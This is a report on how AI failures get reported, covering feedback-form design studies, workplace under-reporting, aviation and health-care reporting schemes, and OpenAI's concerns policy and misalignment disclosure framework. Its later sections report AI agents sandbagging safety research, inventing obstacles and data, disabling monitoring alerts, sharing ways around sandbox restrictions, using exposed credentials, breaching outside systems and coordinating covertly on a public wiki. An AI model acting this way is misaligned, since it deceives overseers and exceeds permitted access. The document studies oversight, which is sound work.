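A customer who uses a supermarket's app to decide what to cook is not looking for flaws the way a bounty hunter is. The supermarket will learn of a bad recipe from her only if she notices that it is bad and thinks it is worth reporting in the app.

### What users notice

In a US survey that Kelley and colleagues ran in May 2025, 70% of respondents said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. The researchers then asked an open question about whether, why and how people check its output. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes (13% said always), and 24% said rarely or never. A quarter described comparing the output with another source, such as a website found through a search engine.

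Some people who don't check said they used AI only for unimportant tasks, and others thought checking would waste the time they had saved. A few had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the results. About 11% of those who answered said they check when something looks suspicious, absurd or contrary to what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that this habit misses errors that are hard to spot. A customer who checks only odd-looking recipes will probably question a cup of salt in a cake, but may not question peanut butter in a satay sauce, where it is a normal ingredient.

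We can't tell from these answers what share of errors people catch. To measure that, a researcher would have to give people output with known errors and count how many they found.

A second survey, reported in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026), gave each of 960 Americans one of 24 scenarios, many based on real incidents. Some participants read only what the user was doing and suggested what might go wrong. Others also read about a failure and judged how likely it was. In one scenario, which closely resembles the supermarket's problem, a cook asks a chatbot for nut-free recipes for an allergic friend and gets one that includes a cereal with nuts.

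When participants had to suggest a failure themselves, 28% of their answers mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 27% mentioned false or invented information. Few mentioned malicious use, developers' misuse of data, undisclosed limits, or unforeseen uses. Li and colleagues think this is because users mostly see outputs and see little of how a company builds and releases a system. The study's design may exaggerate the gap. Most scenarios cast the participant as the user, which may have discouraged people from thinking of users as a source of harm. The participants were also unusually familiar with AI, since 93% already used it.

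The harms people foresaw depended heavily on context. In the cooking scenario they worried about bodily injury, and raised much the same risks whether or not they had read about the cereal. One participant had asked AI for recipes before but wouldn't do so for an allergic guest, because "It could be life and death." So a customer who remembers the allergy while reading the recipe has a fair chance of seeing the danger. She is less likely to recognise a kind of failure she has never thought about. If the assistant mentions a purchase she never told it about, she may find it creepy without realising that the supermarket would want a report.

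### The report control

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of these controls. The researchers inspected 40 products with AI features and found that eight had no feedback control. They compared the other 32, which included ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant. Next, 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each rated three products against 11 criteria, such as how easy the control was to find. Finally, 13 eBay users tried a prototype while imagining that an AI feature had failed them.

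eBay had an interest in the results. Two of the four authors work there, and an eBay grant supported the other two. The company also edited the paper to protect confidential information, and it plans to use a version of the prototype. The two authors from outside eBay ran and analysed the user tests themselves. Thirteen people can reveal that a form is confusing, but not how many users it would confuse. Nor did the study measure whether the prototype brings in more reports, or better ones.

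Whether users notice feedback icons can depend on where the icons are placed. Every tester noticed thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons below an answer, but some missed them when they were on top of an image. Some products hide the icons until a user moves the pointer over the answer or, on a phone, presses and holds it. Others offer feedback on their website but not in their app.

Even testers who noticed the thumbs sometimes searched the menus instead when they had to report something harmful or a technical fault, especially if they thought the thumbs were just for voting. Some expected to complain to the chatbot itself. A developer that relies on thumbs may therefore miss the failures it most needs to know about. Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs, with a bold label such as "Share feedback", and adding a separate "Report a problem" option to the menu.

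A thumbs-down doesn't record why the user pressed it. If one customer presses it because the sauce could kill her guest, and another because he doesn't like peanuts, the supermarket receives two identical votes. It may not even know whether they were rating the answer or the whole feature, since testers disagreed about which one the thumbs applied to. A vote still has some use if the developer has stored the conversation, because it flags that conversation for staff to read.

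**Preset reasons.** Many products offer a list of reasons after a user gives a thumbs-down. The lists that Frik and colleagues examined always covered the quality of the output, such as its accuracy or tone, but only sometimes covered harm, bias or offensive content. Some products put those reasons on a second screen or in a separate reporting process. A user who sees no option for harm may conclude that the company doesn't want to hear about it.

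Most testers liked the list of reasons because it saved effort and made them think the report would reach the right team. But most either weren't sure they could choose more than one reason or wrongly assumed they couldn't. Frik and colleagues recommend six to eight reasons, with "Other" at the end and an instruction to choose all that apply. They also recommend keeping the reasons about harm even if people rarely choose them.

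The wording of labels has to suit the product. Staff objected to labels such as "Being lazy" and "overactive refusal". Testers took "unsafe" to mean physical danger, but eBay also wanted to hear about harassment, so the study suggests "Inappropriate or harmful" instead. For a recipe assistant, physical danger is the main concern, and "Could make someone ill" would be clearer than either.

The label "Do you have any other feedback?" on a free-text box led some testers to think the box was only for problems missing from the list. Some people took a small box to mean that the company wanted a short answer. One tester disliked the word "optional" because it "means you're off the hook". Frik and colleagues still recommend making every detail optional, since users who think they have to explain themselves may leave without sending even a vote.

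The evidence on how to invite comments is mixed. Staff at eBay thought that a promise to "improve the model" offered users nothing. But respondents to the survey by Kelley and colleagues liked statements that feedback improves AI and that they could flag wrong or harmful results. People who like these statements may not fill in a form, so a developer should test both kinds of invitation.

**Consent to share the conversation.** Most products didn't explain what data would go with the feedback. Some sent the vote before the user saw a privacy notice. Many testers expected the company to receive the exchange that led to the problem, but only two thought it might also receive data such as their location or purchase history. One was unhappy about sending a record of the session, partly because they couldn't tell how far back it went.

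A report of the allergy failure is useless if the record doesn't go back far enough. The last answer alone would show the supermarket only a good recipe for satay sauce. Sending the whole conversation would also reveal a guest's medical condition and anything else the customer typed that evening, so the form could show her the messages it is about to send and let her remove some of them. It doesn't need to ask for a screenshot, which many testers said they probably wouldn't bother to provide.

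Some products acknowledged feedback with only a tick that faded away. Testers liked a thank-you message, and several saw it as a sign that the company would take them seriously. Frik and colleagues recommend thanking people, telling them that the company will consider their feedback but probably won't reply, and linking to customer support. That link matters most to someone whose guest is already ill. A developer shouldn't promise to read reports unless it has the staff to do so.

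### Asking users for more than a rating

A few users will do much more than press a button if someone gives them the time and the tools. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, built a website on which people look for harmful behaviour in an image generator, Stable Diffusion. The process has six steps:

- Explore: try out prompts, with worked examples for inspiration.
- Inspect: look at the images, if possible next to those from a second prompt.
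- Reflect: think about how the images could affect you or people you know.
- Report: describe what you saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like if the problem were fixed.
- Discuss: comment on other people's reports in a forum.
- Verify: judge whether other people's reports are clear and whether you can follow their reasoning.

Forty-five students at an American university spent 40 minutes on the site and could use the forum for three more weeks. They wrote 164 reports, 74% of which compared two or more prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until they appeared beside those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Every group had the comparison view, so the study can't show how many of these problems the students would have found without it. Ordinary feedback lacks this kind of comparison. If a supermarket's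 assistant suggested worse meals to people who write in broken English, those customers would see only their own answers and might not notice the difference.

Most of the students, 31 of 45, said the structure of the report form helped them express their thoughts and understand the harms. Students who looked at more of the examples reported more problems for each prompt they tried, but often submitted close variations on what they had seen. Their topics were also narrow. Of the tags they used for affected groups, 37% were about race and 32% about gender.

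Deng and colleagues showed the reports to ten people who evaluate generative AI professionally. The evaluators liked the answers about why something was harmful and to whom, because preference ratings don't contain that information. One valued a tick box that let students say a report concerned their own identity, because it added weight to the report without requiring detailed personal data. Some wanted reporters to rate severity as well, and they expected to need software to make sense of so much free text. These opinions are encouraging, but the evaluators were reading about someone else's model and didn't have to fix anything.

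Deng and colleagues asked 84 crowdworkers to check whether the reports made sense to strangers. On average, about 80% of a report's checkers agreed that they could understand why its writer found the output harmful. This figure doesn't measure whether the reports were correct or whether the checkers themselves thought the outputs were harmful. The checkers and the researchers still found dozens of reports hard to interpret.

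When checkers couldn't follow a report, it was usually because the writing was ambiguous, not because they disagreed about the harm. Deng and colleagues suspect this was partly because the form didn't ask how someone might use the image. One student found it hard to say who would be harmed without knowing the image's intended use. People using a product have real purposes, so a report form inside it can ask about them.

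In a few cases, everyone on the research team understood a report but most of the checkers didn't. Deng and colleagues hypothesize that the writers may have belonged to minority groups with few members among the checkers. If a supermarket customer complains that a "kosher" menu puts cheese sauce on beef, many checkers won't see the problem, and a majority vote might reject a correct report. Someone who knows the dietary rules should read the complaint.

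WeAudit also shows that a good report can take a lot of work. The students took more than 12 minutes on average to submit their first report, and they tried about five sets of prompts per report. A developer could invite a few dozen customers to a session like this, but it can't expect the same effort from someone using the product while making dinner.

### Why people keep quiet

Studies of logs have measured how rarely people use feedback buttons. The reasons are much less certain, because nobody seems to have asked a large sample of people who noticed an AI failure but didn't report it. The table separates the reasons users have given researchers from guesses.

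| Possible reason | Evidence | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Testers told Frik and colleagues that wordy options put them off, and many would skip a screenshot | Users' own statements, but only 13 users |
| Doubt that anyone reads reports | Some of the same testers doubted that staff would read their feedback or fix the problem | Users' own statements, from the same small group |
| Privacy | One tester disliked sending a session record; most didn't mind the company knowing who they were | Weak for shopping; may be very different for health or relationships |
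| Shame | Some people told Kelley and colleagues that they check output to avoid embarrassment | Conjecture, since they were talking about checking rather than reporting |
| Posting publicly instead | Users posted ChatGPT's sycophantic answers online in 2025 | Conjecture, since they may also have pressed the button |

Users who acted on a bad answer may not report it because they are ashamed. A customer who served day-old rice on the product's advice, for example, may feel that she should have known better, and a form that asks whether she checked the recipe will make her feel worse. The form can ask what happened without asking her to justify herself.

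Public posting may appeal to people who want a response. In the WeAudit forum, seven of the nine most frequent commenters had written only one or two reports, and some of the students said they preferred reading and discussing other people's. People who use a feedback form have no audience and usually get no answer. But this evidence comes from a class of students who had a forum available, and it doesn't show that customers who post about a failure would otherwise have reported it. A developer could find out by asking people who post whether they tried the form first.

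The developer could also look for conversations in which a user complained or repeated a question without pressing thumbs-down, and ask some of those users why they didn't press it. The answers would still leave out people who had stopped using the product.

### Waiting for reports or asking for them

A developer can add a feedback button and wait for users to press it, or pick sessions at random and ask those users a question. Both methods produce a biased sample, because the people who respond differ from those who don't.

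Suppose customers notice 900 dull recipes and 100 unsafe ones in a month. If they report 2% of the dull recipes and 20% of the unsafe ones, the supermarket gets 18 reports of dull recipes and 20 of unsafe ones. Unsafe recipes then make up more than half of the reports but only a tenth of the failures that customers noticed. Unsafe recipes can also be underreported. If customers think the thumbs are a vote, and so report only 1% of the unsafe recipes, the supermarket gets 18 reports of dull recipes and one of an unsafe recipe. The supermarket can't tell from the counts alone which way the reports are biased.

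Suppose the supermarket picks 1,000 conversations at random and asks each customer, "Did you notice anything wrong?" In 100 of those conversations, the customer did notice something. The next table shows what the supermarket would conclude under three patterns of response.

| Who answers | Answers reporting a failure | Answers reporting none | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally (10%) | 10 | 90 | 10% |
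| Unhappy customers more often (30% against 10%) | 30 | 90 | 25% |
| Unhappy customers less often (5% against 10%) | 5 | 90 | 5% |

Unhappy customers might answer more often because they have something to say, or less often because they have closed the app. In the second row, 880 people didn't answer. If the supermarket assumes nothing about them, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% (if none of them noticed a failure) to 91% (if all did).

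Random selection lets the supermarket narrow that range. Because it knows whom it asked, it can compare the conversations of people who answered with those of people who didn't. It can also offer some of those who didn't answer a voucher for a reply. But the result describes conversations rather than customers, because a customer who has 50 conversations a month is far more likely to be in the sample than one who has a single conversation.

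The supermarket still needs the button for rare failures. If something goes wrong in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. Neither method finds failures that customers didn't notice. To find those, staff would have to read some of the sampled conversations themselves, including ones where the customer was satisfied.

### One form, before and after

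Here is an invented feedback form for the supermarket's assistant, followed by a redesign. The redesign mostly follows the recommendations of Frik and colleagues, and takes from WeAudit the idea of asking what a corrected output would look like.

| Part of the form | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Where to find it | Thumbs appear when the customer presses and holds an answer | Thumbs below every answer, labelled "Share feedback"; "Report a problem" in the menu opens the same form |
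| First tap | Sends the vote immediately | Opens the form, with a "Send" button that works at once |
| Reasons | Choose one: Irrelevant; Inaccurate; Lazy; UI bug | Choose all that apply: Wrong or made up; Ignored something I said; Could make someone ill; Offensive or unfair; Privacy problem; Technical problem; Other |
| Free text | "Any other feedback?" with one line to write on | "What did you need, and what should it have said? (Optional)" with four lines |
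| Conversation | Sends the last answer without saying so | Shows the whole conversation, says that the app version goes with it, and lets the customer remove messages |
| Reply | A tick that fades | "Thank you. Our team will read this, but we may not be able to reply", with a link to customer service and advice to get medical help if anyone is unwell |

With the old form, the customer with the allergic guest might have pressed thumbs-down and chosen "Inaccurate". The supermarket would have received only that label and the satay sauce recipe, and a reviewer would have found nothing wrong with the recipe.

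With the new one, she could choose "Ignored something I said" and "Could make someone ill", and write, "One guest can't eat peanuts. It should have left out the peanut butter." The conversation would show that she mentioned the allergy in her first message and that the assistant suggested the sauce six messages later. A developer could use this to try to reproduce the failure.

With the redesign, the first tap no longer sends anything, so some customers will give up when they see the form, and the preview of the conversation may put off others. The supermarket can measure this by giving the new form to a random half of its customers. It should compare the number of reports that staff can act on as well as the number of votes, because the new form could easily reduce votes while increasing usable reports.

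## Reports from employees and professionals who work with AI

A clerk at the supermarket's refund desk never uses the recipe assistant, but she sees some of its failures. Every few days a customer brings in an opened jar of spice and says they read in the app that they could get a refund within 45 days. Only the clerk knows that the app keeps repeating this false rule, because each customer has seen just one wrong answer.

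People who work with an AI system, or help build one, often know what a good result looks like and see enough results to recognise a pattern. They can also notice failures that software misses. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes an OpenAI report on a model that did worse work when a task looked like safety research. OpenAI's researchers noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist, but the company's automatic monitors flagged nothing in most of those sessions. Agents can also interfere with monitors, as *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) describes.

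### Why people at work stay silent

The clerk has several reasons not to report the assistant. She gave one customer the refund to end an argument, so doing so would mean admitting that she broke the shop's rules. The form takes ten minutes, and customers are waiting. Her manager championed the assistant, and she likes him. Nobody has been hurt, so she isn't sure that a wrong answer about saffron counts as an incident. She also emailed head office about it in the spring and never heard back.

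Blame, extra work, loyalty, doubt and the lack of any reply are familiar explanations for why people in other industries don't report failures, but there is little evidence on how much each one matters among people who use AI at work. Blame may matter more for professionals than for clerks. A doctor who signs a note that an AI tool drafted is responsible for what it says, so if she reports the tool's mistake, she also reports her own failure to catch it.

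Employees' fear of being punished for reporting problems is reasonable. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports staff at AI companies, cites research by Kohn and others on retaliation. People who had reported inside their company accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator. If nine in ten whistleblowers start inside the company, they would make up nine in ten retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky.

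Hospitals have dealt with under-reporting for decades. Reviewers can measure it by reading a sample of patients' records, listing the harmful events they find, and checking how many of them staff reported. They usually find much more harm in the records than in the reports. People do report most aircraft collisions with wildlife, but that is an unusually easy case, partly because nobody blames the pilot.

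The supermarket could copy the hospitals' method. Suppose it reads 500 refund requests from one month and finds 40 in which the customer quoted a rule that the assistant had invented. If clerks reported three of those, the reporting rate is 7.5%. The supermarket can then ask the clerks why they didn't report the other 37. If they say they didn't know an invented rule counted as a failure, adding a sentence to their training may be enough. If they say their manager would have been annoyed, shortening the report form won't help.

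### How aviation collects confessions

The best-known scheme for getting professionals to report their own mistakes is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has taken reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first collected reports itself, but people were wary of confessing to an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore pays for the system but NASA, which has no power to punish those who report, runs it.

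Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs above her assigned altitude. She sends NASA a report, with her name and telephone number on a separate strip. An analyst reads the report and may call her if something is unclear. NASA then removes her name and other identifying details from the report and returns the strip to her, date-stamped as proof that she filed. The anonymous report can go into a public database.

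The FAA may still learn about the climb from the controller and find that she broke the rules, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if the mistake was inadvertent and she filed her report within ten days. The protection has other conditions, such as a clean recent record, and it doesn't cover crimes or accidents. So a pilot who makes an honest mistake has a selfish reason to report it quickly.

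NASA also alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards and publishes a monthly newsletter, *Callback*, in which pilots read about other people's mistakes. A pilot who reads about a confusing runway sign can see that someone took the report seriously, and she may remember a similar sign she never reported.

| Feature | In aviation | In a scheme for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral recipient | NASA, which can't punish the reporter | A charity or university could do this now |
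| Removal of names | Analysts remove identifying details after any follow-up call | Possible but harder, because a transcript may identify its writer |
| Protection from penalties | The regulator agrees not to fine people or suspend licences for honest mistakes | An employer can promise this to its own staff, but most AI users have no licence to protect |
| Feedback | Alerts, a newsletter and a public database | Easy to copy |
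| Power to order repairs | The FAA can require airlines and manufacturers to act | Depends on laws that a voluntary scheme doesn't have behind it |

The refund clerk would gain little from a promise to protect her licence, because she doesn't have one and the person she fears is her manager. The supermarket could promise not to discipline clerks for mistakes they report, but it would have to keep that promise even when the first report embarrassed someone senior. Doctors are closer to pilots, because a licensing body could offer them something like the FAA's protection.

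Reports from inside an AI company are particularly difficult to anonymize. If only six people know about a training run, an unsigned report about it must have come from one of them. A neutral recipient could protect the source by delaying publication or combining several similar cases, but either step makes the report less useful to whoever has to fix the model.

### A reporting network for AI in health care

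ECRI, an American patient safety non-profit, extended its Problem Reporting Network in August to cover errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI (ECRI, 2026). The network is free and confidential, and has taken reports about medical devices since 1972. ECRI's clinical and engineering experts investigate each report and tell the person who sent it what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI publishes a hazard report with recommendations for manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

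That gives ECRI two of the main features of aviation reporting, an outside recipient and a reply. ECRI can keep a nurse's report confidential, but it can't stop her hospital or a licensing board from penalising her if they learn about the error some other way.

ECRI also surveyed 124 people, most of whom lead work on quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. In 9% of answers, respondents said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, were the tools respondents had encountered most often (37%).

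The 9% comes to about 11 people. It doesn't measure how often AI outputs harm patients, or even the share of hospitals where this has happened, because several respondents could work at the same one. ECRI doesn't say in its announcement how it found the respondents. The figures could be too high if people who had just dealt with an AI error were keener to answer, or too low because safety leaders probably see fewer outputs than the doctors and nurses who use the tools. Even in a random sample of 124 people, the 31% could easily be off by eight points in either direction.

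The most useful finding may be that 35% were unsure, even though most of them have jobs that involve knowing about errors. Some may not see the tools' output. Others may have seen a wrong dose in a patient's notes but couldn't tell whether a doctor or an AI scribe had entered it. A hospital can make the source easier to identify by marking the text an AI tool drafted and keeping the draft, so that a nurse who notices the dose knows to include it in an AI report.

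### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

A developer's staff see failures that outsiders can't, because many happen in training runs long before release. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns and contractors, and handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, including intentional breaches of OpenAI's AI safety policies. An AI safety concern is a good-faith worry that the technology could harm someone, for example because a model gives unsafe answers or the red teaming has gaps.

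Someone who reports misconduct at OpenAI should get an acknowledgement within two business days and normally an update within 30 days. An investigator should gather documents and interview people. Someone with a safety concern should usually begin by discussing it with colleagues. If that fails, or they aren't comfortable doing it, they can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which lets OpenAI exchange messages with them without learning who they are.

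Compliance then asks experts whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. It can take the matter to senior leadership, an internal safety group or a board committee. OpenAI says the process is meant to improve its safety decisions by giving staff more ways to contribute to them, so it is not a formal investigation. It also warns that people can disagree about safety in good faith, so the outcome may not satisfy everyone who raises a concern.

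An investigator can establish whether someone falsified an expense claim, but can't establish in the same way whether a model is safe enough to release. Many safety concerns, though, include a question of fact, such as whether a model contacted an outside website. An employee who raises one of those concerns needs somebody to find out what happened, and checking who made the decision might not do that.

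OpenAI's policy prohibits retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone. Staff can report to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI. But OpenAI lists leaking confidential information to the media as misconduct, although EU law protects public disclosure in some circumstances.

AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of its previous three-page policy. It found that the new 13-page version significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, and called the new policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published one. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the critique arrived, so AIWI's advice may not have caused the changes.

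Most of the remaining gaps affect whether staff can trust the process. AIWI found no binding language that gives employees more power to enforce the ban on retaliation than the law already does, no way to appeal an outcome, and no published measure of how well the system works. AIWI also could not tell how independent Compliance is from OpenAI's lawyers and executives. The assessment is a preliminary reading of the document, and AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of these things in practice.

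AIWI also counts the new deadlines as a major improvement, which seems generous because the two-day and 30-day targets appear only in the policy's section on misconduct. Someone who raises a safety concern anonymously can expect to be told when the review has finished, but OpenAI sets no deadline for that.

### The wiki incident

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents began posting on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years. They left roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the agents were working on timed research tasks and used the wiki to pass answers to one another. Some also shared ways to get around the restrictions on their test environment.

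The first successful post was on 24 May. A moderator noticed the traffic in June and started deleting pages. On 21 June, someone on OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the site the way a person would, and the editing stopped the next day. OpenAI published nothing about the episode. The public learned of it on 4 September, 75 days after the 21 June visit, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective released a reconstruction of the deleted pages.

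Reuters reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept quiet while dealing with the July attack on Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents broke into during a test. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* repeats that report, along with a spokesperson's statement that the legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

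OpenAI said it had treated the episode as research. It had disclosed Hugging Face as a security breach, but the wiki posts looked like more of the misalignment, or unintended behaviour by its models, that it had already described in technical documents. The episode also didn't clearly fit the categories in the EU code of practice that OpenAI had signed. The refund clerk has the same doubt about whether what she has seen counts as an incident, and at OpenAI that doubt kept the company from disclosing the episode.

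An employee who objected to the silence could have raised a concern under the January policy, but Compliance would have asked whether the right people had made an informed decision. If Reuters is correct that the leadership knew and chose not to disclose, Compliance might well have concluded that they had, and the concern could have ended there.

### The disclosure framework

On 16 September OpenAI published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* together with its first six reports. Any employee can now flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe three tracks:

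- A case that is ready for disclosure should become public within six business days.
- A case that needs a minor investigation should become public within 12 business days.
- A case that needs a larger investigation takes longer, with no fixed target. These will generally be complex cases that involve other organisations.

OpenAI may publish a first notice before an investigation ends, but legal or security obligations can delay the details. If reviewers decide against disclosing a case, employees who disagree can appeal to senior leadership. Hürriyet Daily News reports that a case can qualify even if it caused no harm and isn't part of a wider pattern. That removes the main reason OpenAI gave for leaving out the wiki.

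The six cases all come from training or testing.

| What the models did | Details |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote itself notes to disregard its normal constraints | OpenAI found 27 such notes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol left itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data | It often followed the instructions to hide mistakes |
| An internal model searched for exposed credentials, used one, then made up the figures it still couldn't find | The question was about earnings in a California county |
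| Models uploaded material to public websites to get a citation or an image search | They didn't ask the user; October 2025 and January 2026 |
| Models in separate training samples exchanged messages through an internal software store | They read one another's notes and acted on them |
| Agents shared a workbook through public websites | Their instructions were to use only local files; April 2026 |

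OpenAI chose these cases itself and published them on the day the framework began, so they can't show whether the new process gets more staff to speak up or how often such behaviour occurs. OpenAI warned that they are neither a complete list nor representative of the most serious cases, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The oldest case was about 11 months old. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

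The deadlines are tightest where delay probably matters least. A model's notes to itself inside a training run affect nobody outside the company, and OpenAI could publish them in six days. The wiki incident involved someone else's website, so it would probably have gone to the track with no target. Such incidents can take months to disclose. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. OpenAI identified the breach in August while reviewing old records, and told the government on 10 September in an email to a public mailbox. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* quotes an OpenAI executive conceding that the company should have been much faster. In October he promised to alert affected organisations immediately once OpenAI was confident about an incident, but gave no deadline for becoming confident.

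### Who decides what counts

Forlini (2026) points out in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI can still keep cases to itself because the framework is voluntary. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) also noted that the process is internal and voluntary, but considered it a step in the right direction. The appeal route doesn't solve the problem, because an employee who had wanted to publish the wiki incident would have been appealing to the leadership that, according to Reuters, had already decided against it.

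OpenAI replies that somebody had to start. It calls its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and the industry has no explicit standard for which cases to publish. Kai Chen, who leads OpenAI's alignment research, told Fried and Sabin that the company hopes the framework will inform shared standards and regulation. OpenAI also plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

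These are good reasons for OpenAI to write its own rules while nobody else has any, but they don't explain why it alone should judge whether it has followed them. As with bounty reports, it could publish how many cases employees flagged each quarter and how many it disclosed. If it also gave a one-line reason for each case it held back, an employee whose case was missing would notice.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has named four organisations that will examine its systems from the inside. One of them, Apollo Research, will see records of flagged behaviour and of how OpenAI responded. Apollo's task is to assess whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them, but the records would also let Apollo compare the cases OpenAI flagged with those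 OpenAI published.

Such a comparison could help settle an existing dispute. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state may be counting events that OpenAI would classify differently. Without a list of the cases that staff flagged, people outside the company can't tell how many of the 80 its employees had already reported.

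## Report forms, shared databases and legal deadlines

A form that asks for a model's exact version helps whoever has to fix the model, but it may deter customers who don't know it from reporting. Form designers have to weigh every question this way and decide where the reports should go. Some should go to a security body or a public database as well as the developer. The law may require companies to report the most serious failures to the authorities.

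### What each question costs

Suppose a short form brings a developer 100 reports a month, and 50 of them contain enough to act on. The developer adds a question about which product the person used to reach the model, and the usable share rises to 60%. If 84 people finish the longer form, the developer still gets slightly more than 50 usable reports. The question is therefore worth asking if fewer than about one person in six gives up because of it. A further question that raises the usable share from 60% to 65% is worth asking only if fewer than about one in thirteen give up.

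In general, a question that raises the share of usable reports from u to v is worth asking if it reduces the number of reports by a fraction smaller than 1 − u/v. If the product can fill in the answer automatically, as with the app's version, no reports are lost. But this rule treats all reports as equally valuable, and the people who abandon the form may be ordinary users whose failures no expert would have found.

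Existing forms differ greatly in length. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and counted the kinds of information each collects, such as the AI system's name, the date or the harm. The table shows five of the 12.

| Form | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's form for security flaws | 4 | 7 | 11 |
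| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23 to 29 | 13 |
| OECD framework | 7 | 29 | 21 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |

The form used by MITRE, an American non-profit, has 53 fields but covers fewer kinds of information than the OECD's form, which has 29. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. Only two include a question about whether the reporter has made the flaw public or plans to, although recipients said they need to know this to decide what is urgent.

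Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. People who receive reports wanted more detail, while security researchers and red teamers warned that too many required fields would reduce the number of reports. The warning is a plausible opinion, but the consultation didn't measure how many people abandon a form at each question.

### How the FLARE-AI form works

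Longpre and colleagues used these findings to build FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting a flaw in any general-purpose AI system, and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending the evidence may itself be a crime. The answers to the other two questions sort the report into one of four types (a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard) and determine which questions come next. For example, a customer reporting that an assistant forgot their allergy isn't asked to describe an attacker's methods.

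The form has six required fields: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional, so the identifier apparently need not be a name. The form can have up to 30 fields in total, but the rest are optional or appear only when earlier answers make them relevant. Reporters who can't identify the system can answer "unknown", which is better than a guess that sends the developer to the wrong model.

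Some details of the form came from the consultation. Researchers pointed out that sycophancy can look minor in one conversation but be severe across a population, so the form covers harm to individuals and harm to society separately. The heading "Policy violations" became "Potential policy violations" because the original seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong.

At the end, the reporter can download the report as a file that other organisations' software can read. The form also suggests recipients based on the answers, and the reporter chooses among them. This could save a lot of work. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations by hand could take a day or more. At its release on 1 July, however, the demo could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

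Sending a report to more recipients also makes an unrepaired flaw more likely to leak. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could target such a system. FLARE-AI reduces the risk by not storing reports centrally, but it can't control what happens to a copy after delivery.

At publication, nobody had measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs, and Longpre and colleagues left both questions to future research. They had asked security researchers to report real flaws through early prototypes, then fixed the parts that confused the researchers. Experts can therefore probably use the form, but a non-expert, such as a supermarket customer, might still find it confusing.

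### One report, with and without the version

Here is an invented report from the customer with the allergic guest, who noticed the peanut butter in time. The first nine rows contain the opening questions and the required information, and the rest are optional.

| Part of the form | Entry |
|---|---|
| Has it caused harm? | No |
| Could someone misuse it? | No |
| Child sexual abuse material? | No |
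| Reporter | Customer; email address given |
| System | Supermarket's recipe assistant, phone app 2.4; underlying model unknown |
| Type of flaw | Unsafe advice |
| Description | I said one guest was allergic to peanuts. Six messages later it gave me a sauce with peanut butter in it |
| Impact | Could cause physical harm |
| Time | 14 June, 18:20 |
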